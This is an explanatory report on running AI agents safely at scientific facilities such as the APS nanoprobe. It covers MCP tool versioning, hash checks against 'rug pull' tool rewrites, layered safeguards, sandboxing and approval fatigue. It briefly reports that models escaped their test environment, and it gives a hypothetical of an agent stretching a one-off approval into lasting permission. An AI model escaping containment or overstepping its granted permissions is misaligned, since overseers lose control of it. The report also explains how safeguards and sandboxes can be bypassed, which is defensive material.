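*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) used the same three phases and listed old versions and faulty settings as the threats in the last phase. In October 2025, Hou and colleagues revised their scheme, making deployment a separate phase and replacing "update" with "maintenance". Maintenance includes rollback to a stable release, approval of configuration changes, and audits of access and logs, but it has no separate step for retiring a tool.

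This step matters because old tools tend to stay in service. *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026) describes a typical case from experience. A developer releases a new version of a tool but leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks. Weeks later, agents are still calling the old version and getting slightly wrong answers, with no error message. Nwodo calls this the most common failure in long-running collections of MCP tools, but gives no figures.

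### Local packages and remote servers

A facility can pin the version of a package that runs on its own computers. It records the exact release and a checksum for the package and each dependency, and installs only those files. The code then stays the same until somebody changes the record. If the publisher signs its releases, staff can also check that an update comes from the same key holder as before, but they still have to review its contents.

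Pinning doesn't work for a remote server, because the operator can replace the code at any time while the name, description and schema stay the same. Some tools are partly local and partly remote. At the APS nanoprobe, the `segment_image` tool passes images to a neural network at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, so pinning the local code would not prevent the network from changing.

A facility can ask the tool's operator to announce changes and include a version number in every response. If the operator won't, the facility can rerun reference cases on a schedule. If a weekly test fails, all results since the last passing test are in doubt. The tests can miss a change that affects only unusual data. For work that has to be reproducible, running a local copy is safer if the licence and hardware allow it.

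### Detecting a changed description

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. If even one character of the text changes, the hash will almost certainly be different. When the facility approves a tool, it stores a hash of the tool's definition. The harness, or a program between it and the server, later recalculates the hash and blocks the tool if the two hashes don't match.

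MCP doesn't provide this check itself. A standard tool listing contains no hash of the tool's definition, according to SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks* (a "rug pull" is a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it). MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reports that a proposal to require servers to publish a hash was still open in May 2026. For now, facilities have to calculate their own hashes.

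The software company DataStax keeps the hashes in a file alongside its code. If a definition changes, an automated check fails and the developers see the difference as a proposed edit. A program called mcpseal sits between the harness and the server and blocks calls to a tool whose description or schema has changed.

The hash should cover everything the model reads, because an approval dialog may leave out parts of a tool's definition that an attacker could alter. *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project by jkelly-dev1, tested eight changes to tool definitions, and a hash of only the dialog's text caught one of them. One developer chose the eight cases, so they can't show how common such changes are.

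A changed hash shows that a tool's definition changed, but not why. According to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, most alerts come from ordinary updates in which a maintainer has reworded a few sentences. It recommends handling alerts that coincide with a new version separately from the rest. These alerts still need review because even a well-meant rewording can change how the model uses a tool.

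A description hash also can't detect new code behind an unchanged description, or a malicious instruction that was already in the description when the facility approved it. It can therefore supplement version pinning and reference tests but not replace them.

### An update to the scan tool

Suppose the nanoprobe staff have approved version 2.3.0 of the fine-scan tool and stored a hash of its definition. (The details of this update are invented.) A developer adds an option to repeat a scan and average the images, and installs version 2.4.0 on the instrument server. When the harness next requests the tool list, the hash no longer matches. The harness removes the tool from the model's list and refuses calls to it, while the other tools continue to work. The reviewers receive this comparison:

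```diff
  name: aps26id.acquire_fine_scan
- version: 2.3.0
+ version: 2.4.0
  description:
    Acquire a fine scan centred on the given point.
+   Repeat the scan if the signal is weak.
  inputs:
+   repeats: {type: integer, min: 1, max: 10, default: 1}
```

The change lets a scan run past the tool's limit of 1,800 seconds, because the limit applies to the number of points multiplied by the time per point, and the developer forgot to include the repeats. With ten repeats, a scan at the limit would take five hours and give the sample ten times the X-ray dose. The change looks harmless because the tool still makes a single scan by default, but the new sentence makes repeats more likely, since a model could interpret it as advice to repeat any scan with a faint image.

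The controls engineer has the developer correct the time limit. The beamline scientist rewrites the sentence so that the agent repeats a scan only if the user asks. She then tests the tool on a calibration sample to confirm that a single scan gives the same image as before and that averaging doesn't shift the image. The corrected release, 2.4.1, receives its own hash and approval.

Staff first use the updated tool in a few supervised sessions, which is a simple form of staged release. Staging matters more for a tool such as BAIT MCP, which can serve dozens of beamlines, because a mistake in an update could otherwise reach all of them on the same day. If a problem appears, staff can restore the old version, though this won't undo any exposures already made.

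Version 2.3.0 stays in an archive, where ordinary agents can't call it. A scientist with a question about an earlier image can check how that version placed the scan, or repeat the scan under supervision with the same settings. The new image may still differ if the sample, the optic or the beam has changed.

The check could also have missed the update for a while. A server can announce that its tool list has changed, but *RFC 001* (2026) from MCProspero, a company that runs a tool server, reported in March that most harnesses don't handle the announcement. An agent in an open session might keep using the old definition. Its calls would still succeed because the new parameter is optional, so unapproved code would be running the scans.

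The server could not detect this either, because a call contains the tool's name but no reference to the list the harness received (tianpan.co, *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool*, 2026). The blog suggests adding the list's version or hash to each call, so that the server can reject calls based on an outdated list. Until harnesses and servers support this, an instrument's staff can close all agent sessions before installing an update.

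### Suspending and retiring a tool

If a tool gives wrong results or someone reports a serious flaw, the facility should suspend it before investigating. Changing the tool's status in the catalogue is not enough, because some harnesses will already have loaded it. The tool server also has to refuse new calls, and the services behind it have to reject the tool's tokens.

A token may keep working for a time after an administrator revokes it. Hou and colleagues note that this has happened with tokens for GitHub and Amazon's cloud services. One possible reason is that a service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer. Short token lifetimes limit the delay, but staff must also revoke any refresh token. If several tools share a token, revoking it stops all of them, so each tool should have its own.

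Jobs that the tool has already started may continue even after a request to cancel, so staff should confirm that they have stopped.

Many faulty tools keep responding normally. Software such as Kubernetes' *MCP Lifecycle Operator* can install updates automatically and run health checks on tool servers, but a basic health check shows only that a server is running. Du and colleagues advise network and computer maintenance staff to test the affected service against a stated criterion, because a completed repair command doesn't prove recovery. For a scientific tool, this means rerunning the reference cases, plus a new one that reproduces the fault, before lifting the suspension.

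Retirement can be slower because the tool usually still works. Nwodo recommends that every tool have an owner, a tracked version and a "deprecation contract", which gives users an end date and either a replacement or notice that none exists. On that date, the facility can remove the tool from its harnesses and revoke the tool's credentials. The facility should keep the code and the records because people will still use the tool's results.

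### MCP's 12-month policy

Nwodo modelled this advice on a policy that took effect with the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under that policy, each feature is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature still works, but developers should stop relying on it. The proposal to deprecate a feature must give reasons and either explain how to migrate or state that no migration is necessary.

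At least twelve months must pass between the release that first marks a feature as deprecated and its removal. After that, the maintainers can remove the feature or leave it in place for much longer. They can shorten the period to as little as ninety days if the feature has a security flaw with no other fix, and either attackers are exploiting the flaw or a published advisory describes it.

Before this policy, a feature could disappear with little warning. The maintainers added a way to send several requests together in March 2025 and removed it that June. The last abrupt removal came in the July 2026 release, which deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first, according to Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing web interfaces. The Model Context Protocol register of deprecated features lists no removals under the policy so far, so it is too early to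 judge how well the policy works.

The policy doesn't cover individual tools, so a publisher can still withdraw a tool without notice. It also relies on the official development kits to warn programmers, so a laboratory that wrote its own harness without one would have to check the register itself.

Migration can also change a tool's permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, lists "sampling" among the features proposed for deprecation. With sampling, a tool server requests text from the harness's model. The recommended replacement is for the server to call a model provider directly, which usually requires giving the server its own key and network access. The facility should then review the server's permissions again, even if its tool descriptions haven't changed.

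Twelve months is a reasonable notice period for a sound tool with a better replacement. But the facility should suspend a scan tool with a broken travel limit the same day, because even the ninety-day minimum would be far too long.

### When a patch changes a published result

Suppose a group publishes results from version 1.8 of an analysis tool. A year later, someone discovers that a specially prepared data file can make this version run any command. The facility has to stop agents from using it, but readers who want to check the paper still need it, because the patched version, 1.9, also contains a new background correction that changes the numbers.

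The developers could avoid part of this conflict by releasing a version 1.8.1 that adds only the security fix to 1.8. If 1.8.1 reproduces the published numbers from the original data, most readers no longer need 1.8.

Menzo and colleagues want registries to preserve earlier versions of tools and loadouts, so that a registered loadout can serve as executable documentation for a paper. They also want researchers to record the model, its provider, the harness and the tools separately, so that it is possible to change one and keep the rest fixed. In this case, a scientist could run versions 1.8 and 1.9 on the same data without an agent, and any difference in the results would come from the tool.

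An archived environment makes it safer to run the flawed version. It is usually a container image with the old tool, its libraries and its settings. Staff can run it without a network connection or credentials, using a read-only copy of the data and an empty output folder. An attacker who exploited the flaw would then have little to reach. The catalogue should keep these archives out of its ordinary search results, or somebody may install one for everyday work.

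Archives can't preserve everything a workflow used. A company may shut down a remote service or withdraw a language model, and a commercial program may need a licence that has expired. Researchers can save the responses from remote services and models with their results, so that readers can repeat the later steps of the analysis even if they can't repeat the original calls.

### How a skill should change at the APS

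Skills need updates for the same reasons as tools, and also because people learn better procedures as they use an instrument. Du and colleagues recommend a cycle in which staff and agents record observations and propose updates. After evaluation and review by scientists, an update that passes becomes a new numbered version, which staff monitor and roll back if necessary.

As another invented example, suppose the nanoprobe has a new optic, and the agent keeps finding the best focus near the edge of its usual search range. The agent proposes a wider range for the focusing skill. Staff test the change on saved focusing runs and a reference sample, and a beamline scientist checks whether the optic could now come too close to the sample. If she approves, the new version takes effect and staff watch the next few sessions. If focusing gets worse, they restore the previous version.

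A change needs evidence beyond the agent's own report of success. Du and colleagues suggest a conventional analysis, new measurements or an expert's judgement, and they want records of failed and inconclusive attempts as well as successes. A procedure from one instrument also needs a new check before it is used on another. If two agents propose changes at the same time, each proposal should name the version it started from, so that the registry can reject or re-evaluate a proposal based on outdated text.

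The same rules should apply to an agent's memories, the notes that some harnesses save from one session to the next. A memory enters the model's context just as a skill does and can influence the agent as strongly, but it may have no reviewer or version number. Suppose a user allows scans outside the marked area for one sample on one afternoon, and the agent notes only that she allows such scans. The agent could later treat the note as lasting permission. Du and colleagues therefore say that a remembered approval must never authorise a later action.

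They allow memories to provide continuity between sessions, but want a review before any memory becomes shared facility knowledge. Repetition can't replace this review, because three agents making the same claim may all have taken it from one mistaken logbook entry.

### Tracing the results of a faulty tool

If a facility finds a fault in a tool it has used for months, it has to work out which results the fault could have affected. A provenance record, the log that connects each result with the way it was produced, needs at least the following information:

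| Information | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the tool and its environment | Whether the call used the faulty code |
| Arguments, including default values | Whether the call met the conditions for the fault |
| Identifiers of the input and output files | Which results the call produced, and from what |
| Version or response of any remote service | Whether the fault came from outside the facility |
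| Model, harness and tool description | Whether the agent chose the call because of misleading text |
| User, approval and any manual override | Whom to contact, and what that person agreed to |
| Time of the call and time of the log entry | What people could have known when they acted |

The facility can then follow the fault from one result to the next with a simple rule:

```
A result needs checking if:
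    a faulty call produced it, or
    any of its inputs needs checking.
```

Suppose version 2.4.1 of the scan tool turns out to shift an image by one pixel whenever it averages an even number of scans. The log lists 240 scans with this version, 36 of which used an even number. Nine analyses used those 36 images, and two papers used the analyses. If the log didn't record the arguments, staff would have to check all 240 scans, and if it also didn't record the version, they would have to check every fine scan since the beamline opened. The groups can now check the affected analyses, though the shift may be too small to matter in either paper.

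The same search should include skills and memories. If the agent based a new focusing procedure on some of the shifted images, the procedure needs another review. Du and colleagues want records that depend on a corrected source to be marked for review, without deleting the history of how people used them.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want systems to enforce provenance when they capture data. Reconstructing it later is much harder, because file names change and visiting scientists go home. Even a complete log won't show where a result went once somebody copies a number into a spreadsheet or sends an image to a colleague. The facility therefore needs a current address for everyone who used the faulty version, so that it can ask them where the results went.

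## What limits the damage when an approved tool is called wrongly?

Reviewers vet a tool before anyone uses it, so they can't reject individual bad calls, which cause much of the harm. The fine-scan tool at the APS nanoprobe could pass every review and still scan the wrong place. Suppose a user asks for a scan at x = 1000, y = −2624, and the agent drops the minus sign. The resulting coordinates are within the range in the invented record for this tool, so the code works correctly and the beam exposes a part of the sample that nobody meant to scan.

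Narrow tokens restrict the services a wrong call can reach. Within those services, protection has to come from checks on each call as the agent runs. Du and colleagues recommend defence in depth, in which every requested action passes through several controls that don't depend on the model's behaviour. A simple formula shows the appeal:

```
P(a wrong call takes effect) = P(a call is wrong) × m1 × m2 × ... × mk
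```

Each *m* is the share of wrong calls that one layer misses. If 1% of calls are wrong and three layers each miss one wrong call in ten, only one call in 100,000 does damage. This assumes that the layers miss different calls. The missing minus sign gets past any layer that only checks whether a number is in range, so adding more of these layers would not catch it.

### One wrong command, layer by layer

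The layers below are a recommended design. Du and colleagues don't say that the nanoprobe has all of them.

The first safeguard is a schema for the tool's arguments. Menzo and colleagues describe two ways to enforce it. Software can reject a bad call after the model has written it, or the service that runs the model can prevent it from writing anything that doesn't fit the schema. The second method, constrained decoding, avoids failed calls, but not every model provider supports it. A harness that switches to a backup model could lose this protection, so the tool server still has to check the arguments itself. Some systems also check the values against physical constraints, which catches well-formed but impossible values such as a negative exposure time, though the scan with the wrong sign still passes all these checks.

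Next, the harness shows the call to the user and waits for an answer. This is the best chance to catch the missing sign, especially if the harness draws the proposed scan area on the overview image. If it shows only two numbers, the user must remember which side of zero the interface was on.

After approval, the tool server runs its own checks in conventional code, which can take account of things a schema can't, such as the state of the shutter or the number of commands in the last minute. At 12-ID, another APS instrument, software sends live microscope images to a segmentation program that finds the sample's outline, and the scan is kept within that outline. A similar check at the nanoprobe would stop the mistaken scan if the point lay outside the sample, but not if it was the wrong point on the sample.

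The command then reaches the control system. EPICS, the system behind many scientific instruments, represents each motor position, shutter and detector setting as a named channel. Du and colleagues suggest a separate gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS. By default, agents could read a selected set of channels and write to none. Staff would open individual channels for writing when a workflow needs them, and could log and slow down agent traffic without affecting anyone else's. The gateway would let this command through because a fine scan needs to move the scan stage, but it would still stop the agent from moving a mirror further up the beamline.

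The next safeguard is the instrument's shared lock, which makes the agent's scan wait or fail if another program is already moving the stage. Du and colleagues want the lock to record its owner and scope, expire safely if the owner's program crashes, and let operators revoke it. A simple timer would handle crashes poorly because it might release the instrument in the middle of a long scan.

Finally, the firmware limits travel, speed and acceleration, and interlocks protect the shutter and detector. These safeguards prevent a collision no matter where the command came from.

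Unless the user notices the missing sign, the scan will probably run. The layers limit the harm to one unwanted exposure of permitted length, with no damage to the instrument, but that exposure could still damage the user's only sample if it is sensitive to X-rays.

The layers differ most when someone changes the agent's code, or when a skill includes a script that opens its own connection to the instrument:

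| Layer | Where it runs | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Model provider, at the harness's request | No, the harness can stop asking for it |
| Human confirmation | Harness | No |
| Argument and state checks | Tool server | Only for calls that go through the server |
| Read-only gateway | Between the agent's computer and the control system | Yes, if the network has no other route |
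| Instrument lock | Harness, tool server or control system | Fully only in the control system or firmware |
| Travel limits and interlocks | Firmware | Yes |

Du and colleagues consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with the tool's checks as a second layer. As they describe it, though, the gateway restricts which channels an agent may change but doesn't check whether the new values are sensible, so the tool or firmware also needs to limit those values.

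The design argument for these layers is sound, because an agent can't remove a limit that its code can't reach. But Du and colleagues report no comparison of failures with and without the layers, so a facility can't use their account to estimate how many accidents each one would prevent. The facility could estimate this by replaying a collection of wrong calls on a simulator and recording which layer, if any, stopped each one.

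### How BAIT MCP refuses a write during a scan

BAIT MCP, the tool server that can serve dozens of APS beamlines, has no connection of its own to the hardware. It only passes requests to the Queue Server in Bluesky, an open-source Python system for running experiments. The Queue Server keeps a list of measurement procedures, called plans, and passes them to a component called the RunEngine, which carries them out one at a time. By default, BAIT MCP accepts connections only from programs on the same computer.

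The Queue Server handles reads and writes differently. It runs a `read_device` call as a background task, so an agent can check a motor's position during a scan without disturbing the experiment. A `set_device` call goes to the foreground, where the RunEngine has a single slot for both plans and writes. If a scan occupies that slot, the Queue Server refuses the write.

Suppose that during a two-hour scan, the agent reads the sample temperature successfully, then tries to move the sample stage and the call fails. Every BAIT MCP tool returns an `ok` flag, with an error message if something went wrong, so the agent can explain the failure to the user instead of waiting for a reply. Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API* is consistent with this example. It lists separate states for a running queue and a foreground task, and notes that many requests fail unless the manager is idle.

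The refusal doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which makes it much stronger than an instruction in a skill. But it only concerns timing, so if the agent keeps retrying the refused move, the call will succeed soon after two o'clock, even if the new position is wrong.

Du and colleagues also state two limits. First, the RunEngine can block only operations that pass through it. It can't detect an operator who moves a motor by hand, a command typed directly into EPICS, or a second program with its own connection. Second, BAIT MCP relies on the Queue Server being the instrument's only controller. This is the usual arrangement for Bluesky, but the tool server can't enforce it. According to Bluesky's *introduction for users*, the Queue Server can lock access to its queue and working environment. That could keep out other Queue Server users, but a program that writes directly to EPICS would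 bypass the lock.

The other limit is that BAIT MCP relies on the harness for human approval. `set_device` and `run_plan` act as soon as the agent calls them, and `run_plan` skips the queue. This choice makes sense because the operator sits at the harness. She wouldn't see an approval step inside each tool server, and the steps would probably differ between servers. But it makes the same server safer under one harness than another. A facility could reduce this risk by allowing connections only from harnesses with a tested confirmation step.

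### Limits on values and limits on tools

At the APS accelerator, the agent platform Osprey sends every tool call through a common gate, because the accelerator's single control system has no natural boundaries between instruments and no equivalent of the Queue Server to put requests in order. The gate filters commands, checks their scope and limits, confirms authorization and verifies the log before anything reaches the hardware. It also enforces the list of writable channels and their limits.

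The gate is part of the platform, so the author of a new tool can't forget to include it. However, limits on single channels can miss bad combinations, such as two magnet settings that are each acceptable but together steer the beam badly. Osprey also doesn't yet resolve conflicts between two agents trying to change the same subsystem. This hasn't caused practical problems because agents can write so little, but it will need a solution if the APS allows more writing or more simultaneous sessions.

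APEXA, the diffraction agent, instead divides its tools among five specialists, for calibration, analysis, knowledge, motors and visualisation. A conventional program chooses the specialist by searching each request for keywords. The motor specialist has no tool that can overwrite a file or start a long analysis, so it can't do either by mistake.

A keyword router will sometimes send a request to the wrong specialist. "Move the calibration file" might go to the motor specialist, for example, but the request should fail because that specialist's narrow toolset has no tool for moving files. APEXA's division of tools doesn't stop the motor specialist from choosing a bad position, whereas Osprey's limits might, so a facility could sensibly use both. APEXA's division is also part of the agent software, so it offers less protection than a gateway if someone changes that software.

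Du and colleagues point out that the Osprey team independently arrived at a very similar structure. This is some evidence that the design suits large scientific machines, but it doesn't show that it reduces failures, because experienced engineers can share the same untested assumptions.

### When the agent writes its own code

An agent that writes a Python script can do things that no tool schema describes, so the limits have to come from the account and the machine. Du and colleagues recommend running the script under a separate account with few rights, inside a sandbox that contains only the necessary files.

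On Linux, a program called Bubblewrap can create such a sandbox. The simplified command below, with invented folder names, runs an analysis of run 42. (A working version must also make the system's libraries available.)

```
bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv \
      --ro-bind /data/run42    /input \
      --bind    /scratch/run42 /output \
      /usr/bin/python3 /output/analysis.py
```

The script can read the measurements in `/input` but can't change them, and it can write only to `/output`. If a faulty clean-up step deletes every file it can, the group loses its latest results but can recompute them from the original data. `--unshare-all` also cuts off the network, so the script can't send the data anywhere.

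A small mistake in this command can remove much of the protection. Without `--clearenv`, the script would still run, but it could read any API keys in the environment variables of the program that started it. Du and colleagues therefore want staff to treat a sandbox's configuration as security-relevant code. They also recommend limiting memory, processes and computing time so that a runaway script can't stop other work on the machine.

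Many agents need some network access, at least to reach their model. The facility can allow connections to approved model, tool and data services and block the rest. It should also keep credentials in the service that uses them. When the agent asks a transfer server to copy a file, the server can attach the access token itself, so the agent never sees it. Hidden text then can't make the agent reveal the token, though it could still make the agent request a harmful transfer.

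A sandbox doesn't restrict jobs that the agent sends to another computer. An analysis submitted to a cluster normally runs there with the user's rights, even if the script that submitted it was restricted. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, so irreplaceable data still needs a backup that the agent's account can't access.

The advice to use a separate account conflicts somewhat with the design of PegasusAI Studio, a workflow platform that runs agents under the user's own identity and so gives them her access. Studio's version for university clusters reduces the overlap with the user's account by keeping its own home directory and never writing to her real one, which may hold her settings for the same agents. Thareja and colleagues have tested this version with three users on a small test cluster, but not yet at a working facility.

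Studio also compares a workflow's settings with the chosen site and stops a mismatched run before it is submitted and wastes computing time. Some workflows assume that all the computers share a file system, and their jobs may fail with no clear explanation at a site without one.

Other problems appear only after a job has started. In one test, a step that usually fetched data in seconds occupied a computer for forty minutes while the status page showed no failure. Studio now flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual, based on the current run and the previous five. The warning doesn't prevent the mistake, but it lets somebody stop the job before it uses hours of the project's allocation.

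### What is a person's approval worth?

Most of these designs rely on a person for decisions that software can't make. A scientist may notice that a scan is on the wrong side of the sample even when every number is in range. How well this works depends on how often she looks closely enough.

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in a session and 1% of them are wrong. If the harness requires approval for every call and the user spends thirty seconds on each, she needs an hour and forty minutes to find two mistakes. Always clicking "yes" would be right 99% of the time, so she may soon decide that reading the requests is pointless, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the harness requires approval only for the ten calls that move hardware or can't be undone, a careful review takes five minutes.

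Neither Du and colleagues nor Thareja and colleagues report how often users approve requests without checking them, which would be very useful to know. In the black-hole case study, the user approved the agent's repairs and the workflow succeeded, but we can't tell from this how carefully she checked them. Studio's developers limit how often the platform asks whether its advice helped, because users would otherwise learn to dismiss the question. Users could easily learn to dismiss the platform's approval requests too.

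A facility could measure how often its users approve wrong requests by mixing some into training sessions on a simulator. Without that figure, a facility would be unwise to treat confirmation as the main protection against an irreversible mistake.

Studio already requires approval for only some actions. The user must confirm workflow submissions and approve any write outside her workflow and data folders, but the agent can edit files inside those folders without permission. This seems a reasonable compromise, although an edit in a data folder can still do damage if the folder holds the only copy of the data.

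An approval request should show the tool call's actual arguments and, where possible, their position on an image, because the model's summary may repeat the model's mistake. For example, "Scan the centre of the interface" sounds correct even if a coordinate in the call is missing its minus sign.

An approval can also go out of date. A user might approve a scan and then change the sample while the request waits in the queue. Du and colleagues want each approval to apply to a specific target and change, under stated conditions, and want the system to recheck those conditions just before execution.

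For the most serious actions, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend a check against independent measurements that the agent doesn't control. An agent can reason correctly from false information, and a person who sees the same information may agree with its conclusion. If the experiment log wrongly records that a sample holder has been removed, both could approve a move that hits the holder. A camera or position sensor at the instrument could show them that the holder is still there.

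### Screening an experiment before it runs

The controls described so far protect the instrument, the data and the sample, but they don't check whether anyone should carry out the experiment. A request to make a dangerous substance could consist entirely of valid commands, within every limit, from a user with a genuine account.

This problem is most pressing at cloud laboratories, where customers send experiments as code and robots or technicians carry them out. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an agent that learned one such laboratory's scripting language from its documentation and used it to run chemical reactions. They also cite a warning that someone could design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another.

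The roadmap therefore adds a milestone, M17, for screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. One proposal it cites would have cloud laboratories verify their customers' identities and form a security consortium, as gene synthesis companies have done. Such screening is largely voluntary, so a customer refused by one laboratory may be able to try another.

The roadmap was published in July 2026 and gives M17 a first-year target, but it doesn't specify what a screen should check. Judging an experiment's purpose is probably harder than verifying a customer's identity, since the same reaction can have both harmless and harmful uses, and somebody could divide a suspicious procedure among several laboratories. An X-ray facility that already reviews visitors' proposals could start by checking that an agent's requests stay within the approved experiment.

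### How much autonomy to allow

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should increase only as auditable evidence of reliability accumulates. The same agent could then search a database freely and start a short computation within a fixed budget, but would need a person's approval for every exposure of a rare sample.

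Studio has three levels that could express such a policy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it acts but asks about the riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. Thareja and colleagues have not moved any type of action to autopilot. Before they let an agent resubmit a repaired workflow alone, for example, they want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

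Studio has started to record data that could become that evidence. After each failed run, it notes whether the user consulted the assistant, whether she reran the workflow and how the new run ended. It then asks her whether the suggestion helped. Thareja and colleagues had no user responses to analyse when they wrote their paper, and they describe their case studies as observational, so the decision to keep asking for approval is a cautious default that no measurement has shown to be best.

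Approval records could also help, but approval fatigue makes them hard to interpret. A run of 300 requests without a correction could be as reassuring as 300 passed reference tests, but only if users had checked every request. If they had clicked "yes" without reading, the record would look just as good, and the facility might remove the confirmation step on the basis of unchecked approvals. The facility should therefore check a random sample of approved actions against their results before it gives an agent more freedom.
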